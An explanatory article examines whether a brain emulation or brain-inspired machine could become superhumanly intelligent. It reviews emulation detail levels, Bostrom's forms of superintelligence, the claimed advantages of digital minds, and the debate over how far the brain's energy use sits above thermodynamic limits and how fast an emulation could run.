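# Could a copied or brain-inspired machine exploit the brain's inefficiencies to become superhumanly intelligent?

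## What would it mean to improve on the brain's hardware?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model would reproduce the parts of a particular brain, and their interactions, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built such a model of a human brain. Neuromorphic computing is an existing branch of engineering that designs chips and algorithms using selected features of nervous systems, without copying any one brain. Since at least the early 1990s, some writers have argued that a machine modelled on the brain could surpass the original. The brain evolved with slow, noisy components, a tight energy budget and a skull that limits its size. A machine that did the same work in better materials would escape those limits and might think faster or better than any human.

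A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branches, called dendrites, collect signals from other neurons. When the combined input pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. Many axons have a fatty sheath, called myelin, that insulates them and speeds up the spike. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike usually triggers a release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes both the synapses and the wiring between neurons. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and they regard synapses as the main place where the brain stores what it learns.

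The usual count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons and some 84 billion other cells, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Only about 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that carries out much of perception, language and planning. The total number of neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024) compared the available studies in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and found that they leave a range of 61 to 99 billion.

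Synapse totals are even less certain, because researchers get them by multiplying a neuron count by an average number of synapses per neuron, as *On human nanoscale synaptome* explains, and both numbers vary widely between studies. A cortical neuron receives about seven thousand axon terminals, according to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*. That would give the cortex alone about 10^14 synapses, and the same average across all 86 billion neurons in the brain would give 6 × 10^14, hence the customary range of 10^14 to 10^15. The whole brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, though most writers round the power to 20 watts.

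### Copying a brain and borrowing from one

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where one program mimics the low-level workings of another program or machine. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes it from simulation, which matches a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces those results by matching the system's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of description.

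The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely give a plausible but invented answer, because a diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

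To make an emulation, researchers would have to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the images into a connectome (a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them), work out how strongly each part acts on the others, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would also have to give the emulation at least a simple body and surroundings.

A neuromorphic engineer has an easier task. She might use the brain's spikes, or its placement of memory and computation together, and leave out everything else. The artificial neural networks behind today's AI systems use even less of the brain's design. Their units typically add up weighted inputs and pass on a number instead of firing spikes, and training adjusts the weights. Zanichelli and colleagues drew up a scale from pure simulation to full emulation. Ordinary artificial networks fall near the bottom on most counts because they have one type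 of neuron, invented wiring, and little or no representation of time. Models at the top have a verified connectome, many cell types, and connections that grow and disappear as they do in living tissue.

### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, a workshop participant. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

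| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as functional modules, with the wiring typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their average activity over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing properties, firing states and changing synapses |
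| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The way proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | The location of those structures and the cell's internal geometry |
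| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Many models at level 4 use point neurons, which treat the whole cell as one unit that sums its inputs and fires. Level 5 calls for compartmental models, which divide the neuron into electrically distinct segments. Modelling the brain at the more abstract levels requires knowing what each brain region computes, which nobody fully knows. The most detailed levels rely on familiar physics but require enormous amounts of data and computing, which at level 11 may be impossible to obtain even in principle.

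In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary detail between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about abstract models. Another two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, even if mature ones could run mostly on levels 4 and 5. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones's view that a copy would have to include molecular detail and that the project is therefore infeasible. How much detail is needed is still an open question. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues call it strictly empirical and list glial cells, hormones and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) among the details that may or may not matter.

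The optimists' case depends on scale separation, which a system has when its large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the computation only through the bits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so anyone who wants to predict the large eddies has to track the small ones too. If the brain has scale separation at some level above the atom, a model at that level can capture everything that matters to behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

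Given a suitable level, they argue, the modeller needs surprisingly little insight. She needs a database of the parts and their connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Suppose that synchronised oscillations help the brain to bind separate features into one concept. A correct model of the neurons will then produce the oscillations, whether or not anybody has noticed what they are for. Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), compared the process to porting software, that is, moving a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program that she does not understand. (Hanson's "upload" is the informal word for an emulated person.)

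But Sandberg and Bostrom say researchers still need some theory to tell relevant data from irrelevant data, and some knowledge of higher-level function to test whether the copy works. A method that can copy a mind without understanding it also may not be a method for improving one, so it may not be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls an "extendible method".

Whether an emulation succeeds also depends on the standard used. The roadmap's criteria start with a parts list, followed by a model that shows basic states such as sleep and waking, one with the full learning capacity of the species, and one that is recognisably a particular individual. Beyond these are an emulation that can hold down a human job, one that has conscious experience, and one that is the same person as the original. An argument about superhuman intelligence needs an emulation that can learn and work, but it can leave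 consciousness and personal identity aside. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that learning and work require no strong metaphysical assumptions.

### Speed, numbers and quality

"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and the EA Forum's wiki condenses his definition of each in a separate entry. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

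Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is an emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his passage in which a mind running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Copies of an emulation, suitably organised, might qualify as the collective form, which does best on work that divides into parallel parts. The quality form is harder to define, and Bostrom approaches it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would presumably still not prove a theorem.

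He also held that the differences might not last. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, each form has its own "direct reach", the tasks it handles well by itself, but any of them could in time create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". On that view, a copied brain would need to achieve only one of the three forms.

### The argument and the people who make it

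Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Other hardware can reproduce the brain's function.
2. The brain has inefficiencies that this hardware lacks.
3. Engineers can remove those inefficiencies and leave the function intact.
4. The gain is large enough to count as superhuman intelligence.

Hanson defended the opening premise by arguing that ordinary physics is finite and local and that brain states survive small disturbances, so a "good enough" model of each small unit should exist, though it may be hard to find. Sandberg and Bostrom add that whatever the brain does that affects behaviour must be computable, that scientists must be able to understand the components well enough to model them, and that the model must fit on a computer that people can build.

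Scale separation also matters for removing inefficiencies, because it would let an engineer replace a biological part with a more efficient one that has the same effect on its neighbours. Some changes rely on this assumption more than others. Running the whole model and its surroundings faster preserves every relation between the parts, but shortening only some delays, or replacing a neuron with a simpler unit, assumes that the discarded detail didn't affect how the brain functions.

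Hanson, an economist, was an early advocate. In *Lillipution Uploads*, a 1992 message to an online nanotechnology group, he supposed that an uploaded brain on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than a person. His 1994 article focused more on copying. If an upload can duplicate itself as easily as a file, he argued, the population of skilled workers can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Sotala (2012) surveyed such benefits systematically in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, and Bostrom's book brought a similar list to a wide readership two years later.

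More recently, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They add that their comparison of transistors with neurons is about what physics permits, not how much computation it would take to simulate a real neuron. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective applies the same reasoning to artificial neural networks, whose growth isn't limited by metabolism, skull size or the width of a birth canal.

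### The advantages they claim

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. The hardware list begins with speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. The brain can therefore perform at most about a hundred sequential steps in a second and has to rely on doing many things at once. Signals in the brain travel at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. Signal speed also limits size. If a signal must cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain cannot exceed about a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet.

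A computer can also have more computing elements than fit in a skull. It can hold more in working memory than the four or five items a person can, though Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. Its parts are more reliable and do not tire, and it can take input from millions of sensors.

Sotala distinguishes between gains in serial and parallel processing power. Greater serial power makes a mind faster, and even a 10% speed advantage gives it the equivalent of more than an extra month each year. Greater parallel power may not make it faster, but could let the mind pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

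A brain running as software could be edited. An experimenter could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happened. Sotala imagines a mind that tries out modifications on thousands or millions of copies of itself, tests each one at length and deletes the failures. It might also find better algorithms for what it already does. He gives an example from ordinary computing: performance on one production-planning benchmark improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from algorithms.

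Both authors expect new mental modules that would do for programming or engineering what the visual system does for sight. Sotala adds that an upload could control its motivation, for example by saving a snapshot of itself while fresh and keen and restarting from it whenever boredom set in. He also warns that a mind with access to its own motives may edit itself into the delusion that it has achieved its goals.

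Copying offers other advantages. Raising and training a human worker takes two decades or more, while copying a digital one takes as long as the file transfer. Bostrom expects a "copy clan" with a single shared goal to avoid the quarrels and free-riding of human organisations. Sotala describes a "superorganism" whose members accept deletion because other copies survive. Digital minds might also exchange memories and skills directly. Bostrom says the first generation of emulations could not do this, because it requires a standard format for memories that copied brains would not have.

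Sotala's remaining category is human handicaps that a digital mind might shed. People answer an easier question in place of the hard one they were asked. They imagine other minds as copies of their own, and they may have evolved to believe what wins them allies rather than what is true. An artificial intelligence might never acquire such biases, whereas an upload would start with all of them and have to edit them out.

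That difference affects most of the advantages in his survey, because they depend on how easily someone can modify the mind in question. The main exceptions are the hardware advantages, which depend on progress in hardware, and copying, which depends on having enough machines to run the copies. Designers can build an artificial intelligence to be easy to modify later, but an upload would have a human brain's architecture and might be created before anyone understood it.

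## How inefficient is the brain, and by what standard?

The argument for surpassing the brain assumes that the brain wastes something, and how much it wastes depends on what is measured. In *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay that set off much of the recent debate, Jacob Cannell distinguishes several measures: the energy and space an operation takes, the delay in finishing a task, the size and depth of the circuits that do it, and the amount of experience needed to learn a skill. A brain can do well on one measure and badly on another, sometimes because evolution sacrificed one to improve the other.

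Cannell accepts, for example, that the brain runs about a million times slower than a digital computer, but he thinks this slowness makes good use of limited power. The same amount of power can run a small memory very fast or an enormous memory slowly, and the brain does the latter. He estimates that one graphics processor (GPU) from 2021, the kind of chip most AI systems run on, could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would therefore take about a thousand GPUs. Together they could run a thousand copies of it at once, though each copy would still use far more energy than a brain because the chips have to move so much data.

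Cannell estimates that, leaving out the machinery for cooling and cell maintenance, the brain is probably about ten times wider than it needs to be, and at most a hundred times. But a smaller brain with the same power consumption would run hotter, so evolution could not have shrunk it that much.

Energy is the most contested measure. Informed people disagree about the brain's energy efficiency by a factor of about a hundred thousand, mostly because they compare the brain with different things.

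### The limits that evolution worked under

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and in infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Animals have to get this energy from food, and Jamadar (2025) describes the outcome as a brain that minimises energy use while maximising computation. The brain uses more energy than any other organ, but it is also remarkably efficient for the amount of computing it does.

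The brain had to stay cool as well as fit the skull and the birth canal. Cannell puts the power density of brain tissue at about ten times that of the rest of the body, and he counts the human ability to sweat over the whole skin among the adaptations that made such a large brain possible.

Cells can also build only with materials they can grow, so an axon is a tube of fatty membrane filled with salty fluid rather than a copper wire or a glass fibre. It conducts a spike by letting ions (charged atoms) through the membrane at one point after another, which is slow. It then has to pump the ions back, which takes a lot of energy.

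The neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin have tried to use limits like these to explain the brain's design. According to *Brain power*, a commentary on the cortex's energy use, they combined many findings into a set of principles. The findings concern the use of all-or-nothing spikes, codes that spread a message over many neurons, how information divides among nerve tracts of different sizes, and the variety of computations that different brain areas perform.

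*Making BREAD*, a review of what AI might borrow from biology, gives examples of this economy. The brain keeps its wiring short by packing it in three dimensions, whereas current chips are mostly flat, and by having many local connections but few distant ones. Even so, any two neurons are only a few connections apart. The long-distance fibres with myelin sheaths have few ion channels along their length, so although they fill about half the human brain, they use less energy than the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and dendrites.

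These traits make the brain hard to beat at thinking on about 20 watts with parts that have to grow. A designer with a power station and a chip factory isn't bound by those limits, and so has no reason to keep the traits.

### Where the energy goes

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, worked out the standard budget for rodents. Each spike lets sodium ions into the cell, and protein pumps must push them out again by burning ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. One can calculate an event's share of the fuel from how many ions it lets in and how often it happens.

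Attwell and Laughlin concluded that spikes use 47% of the signalling energy. The effects of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, on the receiving neuron use another 34%. Maintaining the resting voltage uses 13%, and recycling the glutamate uses 3%. They also calculated that one extra spike per neuron per second would raise the tissue's oxygen consumption by 145 millilitres per 100 grams per hour.

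Later researchers revised these shares because the original budget had extrapolated the energy use of a spike from the squid's giant axon. Vertebrate axons waste much less sodium because of when their sodium and potassium channels open, according to the review *Synapses*. The estimated energy use per spike fell from 3.84 × 10^8 ATP molecules in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* to about 1.19 × 10^8 in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. The revised shares below come from *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* and assume that neurons fire four times a second.

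| Use of energy | 2001 budget | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 22% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | about 50% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |

*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the early calculations probably also underestimated how often synapses release transmitter. Correcting that further raises the estimated share of energy used by synapses, which most of the later work treats as the main consumers of energy.

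The 2025 review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the corrected figure for sodium entry during a spike at only 25% above the theoretical minimum. A neuron that signals by moving ions across a membrane could therefore save little energy on each spike. But that minimum assumes ions and a membrane, and some other kind of wire might send the same message with much less energy.

The brain uses part of its energy to maintain its cells. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, estimate that only about half directly serves information processing. They blocked one maintenance process after another in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured how much oxygen consumption changed. Rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats each used a lot of energy, while making proteins used little. Other estimates put maintenance at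 about a fifth of the total, and Yu, Herman and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, call the division "highly debated". A machine that does not have to keep cells alive would not need this energy, but on these figures that would at most halve energy use.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided energy use by function rather than by cell part, separating the energy used for computing from the energy used to carry the results elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives about 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Both are small parts of the familiar 20 watts because that figure is the energy content of the glucose available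 to the whole brain.

The ratio depends on where one draws the line between computing and communicating, but the same imbalance appears in electronics. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. So copying the brain's computation perfectly while ignoring its wiring would leave out most of the energy use.

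Levy and Calvert also give reasons to think the brain is both efficient and wasteful. They calculated how many synaptic transmissions it should take to fire a neuron if evolution had maximised the bits computed per joule. They got about 2,000, close to the roughly 2,500 they estimated by another method, which suggests that the need to save energy did shape the cortex. But they also found that a neuron's computation falls short of the physical ideal in bits per joule by a factor of 10^8.

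### Seventy million times the Landauer limit

That physical ideal comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The physicist Jess Riedel explained the reasoning to a grant-making foundation in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Erasing a bit reduces the number of states that the computer could be in, and therefore its entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to take up the difference, and temperature is the exchange rate between entropy and energy. For a brain the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, about 310 kelvin. The limit is then

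1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

To compare the brain with this limit, suppose that it has 10^14 synapses and that each passes on a signal about once a second. At 20 watts, each of these synaptic events costs

20 ÷ 10^14 = 2 × 10^-13 joules,

which is about 7 × 10^7 times the Landauer limit. The inputs are rough. With 10^15 events a second the ratio falls to 7 million, and if only half of the energy serves information processing it falls by half again. It still comes out in the millions.

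If the brain spent all its 20 watts on erasing bits, using the minimum possible energy per bit, it could erase about 10^22 of them a second. Riedel accepts this as an upper bound but expects the brain's real computation to be far below it, partly because most of what happens inside a cell produces heat without computing anything.

The ratio of 70 million compares a synaptic event with the erasure of a single bit. A synapse may do much more than that, so the ratio does not mean that a better machine could do the brain's work on a seventy-millionth of the power. Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about a factor of a million from the thermodynamic limit. On the numbers above, that would be right if each synaptic event did the work of about seventy erasures.

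Commenting on Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that a synapse transmits one spike with some 10,000 transmitter molecules, which the cell must then collect again, and that thousands of ions flood through the membrane and have to be pumped back out. Each of these steps is thermodynamically irreversible and so dissipates energy. He could not see how such a system could be within three orders of magnitude of the greatest efficiency physics allows at the brain's temperature.

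### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks this reasoning sets the wrong standard. He makes three changes to it, and together they remove nearly the whole gap.

Cannell first argues that the usual Landauer limit applies only to a bit that is as likely to be wrong as right, or to a computer with unlimited time. A more reliable bit needs more energy because thermal noise can flip it, and the chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Keeping the error rate to 1% takes about 0.1 eV, and a bit that almost never fails needs about 1 eV, some fifty times the limit.

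Cannell then argues that a synapse does at least what a connection in an artificial network does, which is to multiply an incoming signal by a stored weight. The synapse does this in analog form, representing a quantity by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. That number varies randomly by about its square root, so telling 256 levels apart, which is 8 bits of precision, takes about 256² or 65,000 particles. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication takes about 6,000 eV. For the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, he calculates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds that the predicted number of particles roughly matches the number of ions that actually cross the membrane in a typical transmission. If he is right, synapses need the large number of ions that Yudkowsky objected to in order to compute this precisely.

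Finally, Cannell adds the energy used by the wiring. He treats any ordinary wire, including an axon, as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile has to copy the bit from its neighbour, which takes the energy of one reliable bit operation. This comes to about 1 eV per bit per nanometre, or roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and he notes that real wires on chips use about this much. Applied to all the brain's axons and dendrites, at ten bits a second, the rule gives about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts for less reliable signals.

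The two minimums add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual consumption to be 10 watts, which would be 5 to 50 times the minimum. He summarises this as within about one order of magnitude. With the more usual figure of 20 watts, consumption would be 10 to 100 times the minimum.

The synaptic part of this estimate depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits per synapse. Cannell defends that number by noting that artificial networks, in practice, need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. But he also cites measurements of real synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that average about 5 bits. Because the number of particles grows with the square of the number of levels, a 5-bit synapse would need only about a thousand particles, and the minimum would fall by a factor of 64. Cannell grants that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but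 argues that the few precise ones dominate the average. Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex actually uses 0.1 watts for computation, which is already at the very bottom of the range that Cannell calls the minimum. The two estimates may define computation differently, but if they don't, his minimum is probably too high.

Cannell supports his conclusion by comparing the brain to GPUs. He estimates that GPUs are within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limits and that the brain does a similar amount of computing on about a thirtieth of the power. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objected that the comparison lacks a common unit, because a chip's FLOP/s rating has a precise meaning in computer engineering and "synaptic operations" per second do not.

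### A law of physics or a limit of engineering?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, is the most direct reply. It argues that none of Cannell's extra energy requirements follows from thermodynamics.

On reliability, DaemonicSigil pointed out that a computer can recover part of the energy that holds a bit in place. Only kT ln 2 has to end up as heat, however reliable the bit is. Multiplication doesn't physically require analog signals. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital machine that multiplies them and then discards them has to release the heat of at most 16 erasures, or 0.32 eV. Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV is nearly 20,000 times as much. Moving a bit along a wire has no minimum energy requirement either, because moving data in general has none. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance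 without using energy, and slowing it down at the other end could recover the energy of its launch.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose all of a bit's energy each time they erase it. He called the 0.32 eV figure nonsense because it leaves out the circuits and wires that any real multiplier needs. His objection is reasonable, because a multiplier produces many intermediate results and an ordinary one erases them as it goes. Reaching 0.32 eV would require a reversible computer, which keeps enough information at every step to run backwards and so erases almost nothing. No practical reversible computer exists.

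Another commenter objected that "near the thermodynamic limit" is misleading shorthand for "near the limit unless somebody makes reversible computing work". Cannell conceded that this was fair and he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell's concession doesn't settle the dispute over wires, because his critics think he is wrong about wires in conventional computers too. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, gives the clearest explanation in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit down a wire. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much simpler. That voltage is about 700 times higher than the wire needs, and because the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, the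 loss is about 500,000 times greater than necessary.

If Byrnes is right, the energy lost in real wires matches Cannell's formula only by coincidence. A chip with low-voltage switches, or with tiny converters that raise the voltage in front of each transistor, could lose far less energy in its wires and still erase bits in the ordinary way. Byrnes lists several such devices that should work in principle. He doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon, because manufacturing billions of working devices is much harder than getting one to work in a laboratory.

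A commenter named spxtr tested the formula on an existing 100-metre rigid coaxial cable, in a calculation reprinted in Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). With a one-watt input signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and could carry up to about 160 billion bits a second. That comes to about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or a two-hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had presented as a lower bound. Cannell answered that such a cable is far too thick to stand in for the wiring of a chip or a brain. This is true, but it means the bound applies only to thin wires packed close together.

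Riedel raised his doubts before the dispute, and they concern the unqualified Landauer limit. In his conversations with Open Philanthropy, he said that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than a message of a few bits requires. Some biological systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Engineers have built special devices that come close to Landauer's limit, but no useful general computer does, and Riedel thinks the problem is so hard that evolution probably hasn't solved it either. He is more hopeful than Cannell about reversible computing in theory. Known methods for converting an ordinary computation into a reversible one make it only two or three times slower and require modestly more memory. But he sees no point in converting present machines, which lose thousands of kT per operation for other reasons.

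On this evidence, the brain's energy use is millions of times above Landauer's limit, and nobody in the dispute has shown otherwise. Cannell's narrower claim, that the brain would be hard to beat on energy efficiency using the kinds of parts engineers can now mass-produce, is plausible and mostly holds up. But his derivation of a factor of ten fails because it relies on an assumed precision for synapses and on a model of wires that the physicists who examined it reject.

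### How the prize was judged

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered the $250 prize in April 2023 because Cannell's analysis impressed him and he could not check it himself. He said from the start that he would not decide who was right, but would reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims and advanced the debate. He excluded arguments about what those claims implied about the danger from AI. He then found DaemonicSigil's post unconvincing because it seemed to rely on exotic reversible machines that Cannell had set aside.

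The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments, and in July he named four winners, who received $150 each. Cannell himself paid part of the money. According to the award post, Byrnes won for his patience and his account of the wires, DaemonicSigil for a further post with detailed calculations of the time and energy it takes to erase a bit, and spxtr for the cable. Ege Erdil won for pressing both sides to state exactly where they disagreed and for suggesting the cable test.

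All four had argued against Cannell on at least some points, but the award was not an expert verdict, since Gietelink Oldenziel called his own assessment that of a layman. He said he had once been very sympathetic to Cannell, and had even given a talk on his ideas, but had become "much more skeptical". He now thought the tile model of wires "likely invalid" and wanted it peer-reviewed, though he still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in brain design sensible.

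### What the dispute decides

The distance to the limit matters to Cannell because it determines how much hardware can improve after it matches the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than it could be, chips that equal it could still improve a millionfold, which he estimates would take perhaps two decades at recent rates of progress. An AI that helped to design chips might achieve those gains much faster. If the brain is already close to the practical limit, chips that match it will already have made most of their possible gains.

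This reasoning is about computing per watt, so it doesn't limit a machine that can use more watts. In the prize discussion, Byrnes imagined a machine that needed a thousand times as much power as a brain to perform equally well. It would use 20 kilowatts, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $3 an hour, well below his local minimum wage. He also noted that even if the brain's efficiency were unbeatable, a designer could grow neural tissue in vats, in pieces far larger than a skull could hold, and cool it with liquid much colder than blood.

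Cannell largely agreed, but noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which carry their power supply with them, and that it limits how many machines can run. He put the world's power production at less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. He added that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter bottleneck than electricity at the time. He described the whole advantage of silicon as using enormous amounts of energy to think faster.

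So existing chips are less energy-efficient than the brain, contrary to the premise that other hardware lacks the brain's inefficiencies. Cannell calculates that a GPU running a brain-sized network would need 300 kilowatts just to fetch every connection weight from its memory a hundred times a second. The brain avoids this energy use by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it. A brain copied onto such hardware would think much less efficiently than the original, and any advantage would have to come from using more power. One megawatt, a small supply for an industrial site, could power 50,000 human brains.

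## How much faster could an emulated brain run?

A machine with more power than a brain can spend it on speed. Popular accounts often put the possible gain at two million, which is a ratio of signal speeds. An electrical signal in a wire travels at about 2 × 10^8 metres per second, or two thirds of the speed of light. A spike in one of the fastest axons travels at about 100 metres per second:

2 × 10^8 ÷ 100 = 2 × 10^6.

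The ratio of signal speeds rises to 400 million for the slowest axons, which conduct at about half a metre per second. Comparing clock rates gives a ratio similar to the popular figure, because a 1-gigahertz processor takes a million steps in the time a neuron firing at its maximum rate needs for one spike.

These ratios compare signals travelling the same distance. But a machine that can hold a human brain's synapses is much bigger than a brain. At 100 metres per second, a spike crosses 10 centimetres of brain in 1 millisecond. A signal in a wire takes 0.5 microseconds to cross a data centre 100 metres long. An emulation that filled the building could therefore send its longest messages 2,000 times faster than the brain does, which is a thousandth of the popular figure.

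Even 2,000 leaves out the time network equipment takes to pass the message on and the time a chip takes to work out the message's effect on the receiving neuron. These delays can easily exceed the travel time. On LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network, according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which is long enough for a signal to travel more than 200 metres along a wire.

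But not every spike has to arrive quickly. Many axons are short or slow, and an emulation has to reproduce their delays anyway. Feng and colleagues take advantage of this in their simulator. In their model of a human brain, the delay before a spike arrives averages about 76 time steps and can be as long as 354. The program first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses any spare time to send those due later. A programmer can also put neurons with short delays between them on the same chip. The fast long-distance axons are still a problem. If an emulation speeds up everything else more than it can speed up those axons, it changes the relative timing of the brain's signals, and nobody knows how much change a mind would tolerate.

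### Speed, heat and memory

Making the machine as small as a brain would recover the full two-million-fold gain if heat were not a limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell considers an ideal device with as many synapses as a brain, each of which stores a weight and does its own multiplication. He assumes that the device uses as much energy per operation as the brain, whose total power he puts at 10 watts. The device's power use therefore rises in proportion to the number of operations it does per second.

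| Clock rate | Speed relative to a brain | Power | Heat per square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 | 10 W | 1 kW |
| 1 MHz | 1,000 | 10 kW | 1 MW |
| 1 GHz | 1,000,000 | 10 MW | 1 GW |

The last column uses Cannell's figure of 0.01 square metres for the brain's surface. At 1 megahertz the device gives off about as much heat per square metre as a GPU, which engineers can cool with large heat sinks and fans. At 1 gigahertz, if it could lose heat only by radiating it, its surface would reach about 11,500 kelvin, twice the temperature of the surface of the sun. (A sphere with the volume of a brain has five or six times the surface that Cannell assumes. That lowers the temperature only to about 7,500 kelvin, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature.)

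The same trade-off between speed and power applied to the brain's evolution. Neurons work at about 70 millivolts, and Cannell calculates that a digital circuit at such a low voltage could still switch a thousand times faster than they do. But a brain that fast would draw 10 kilowatts and need a thousand times as much food, so it could not have evolved.

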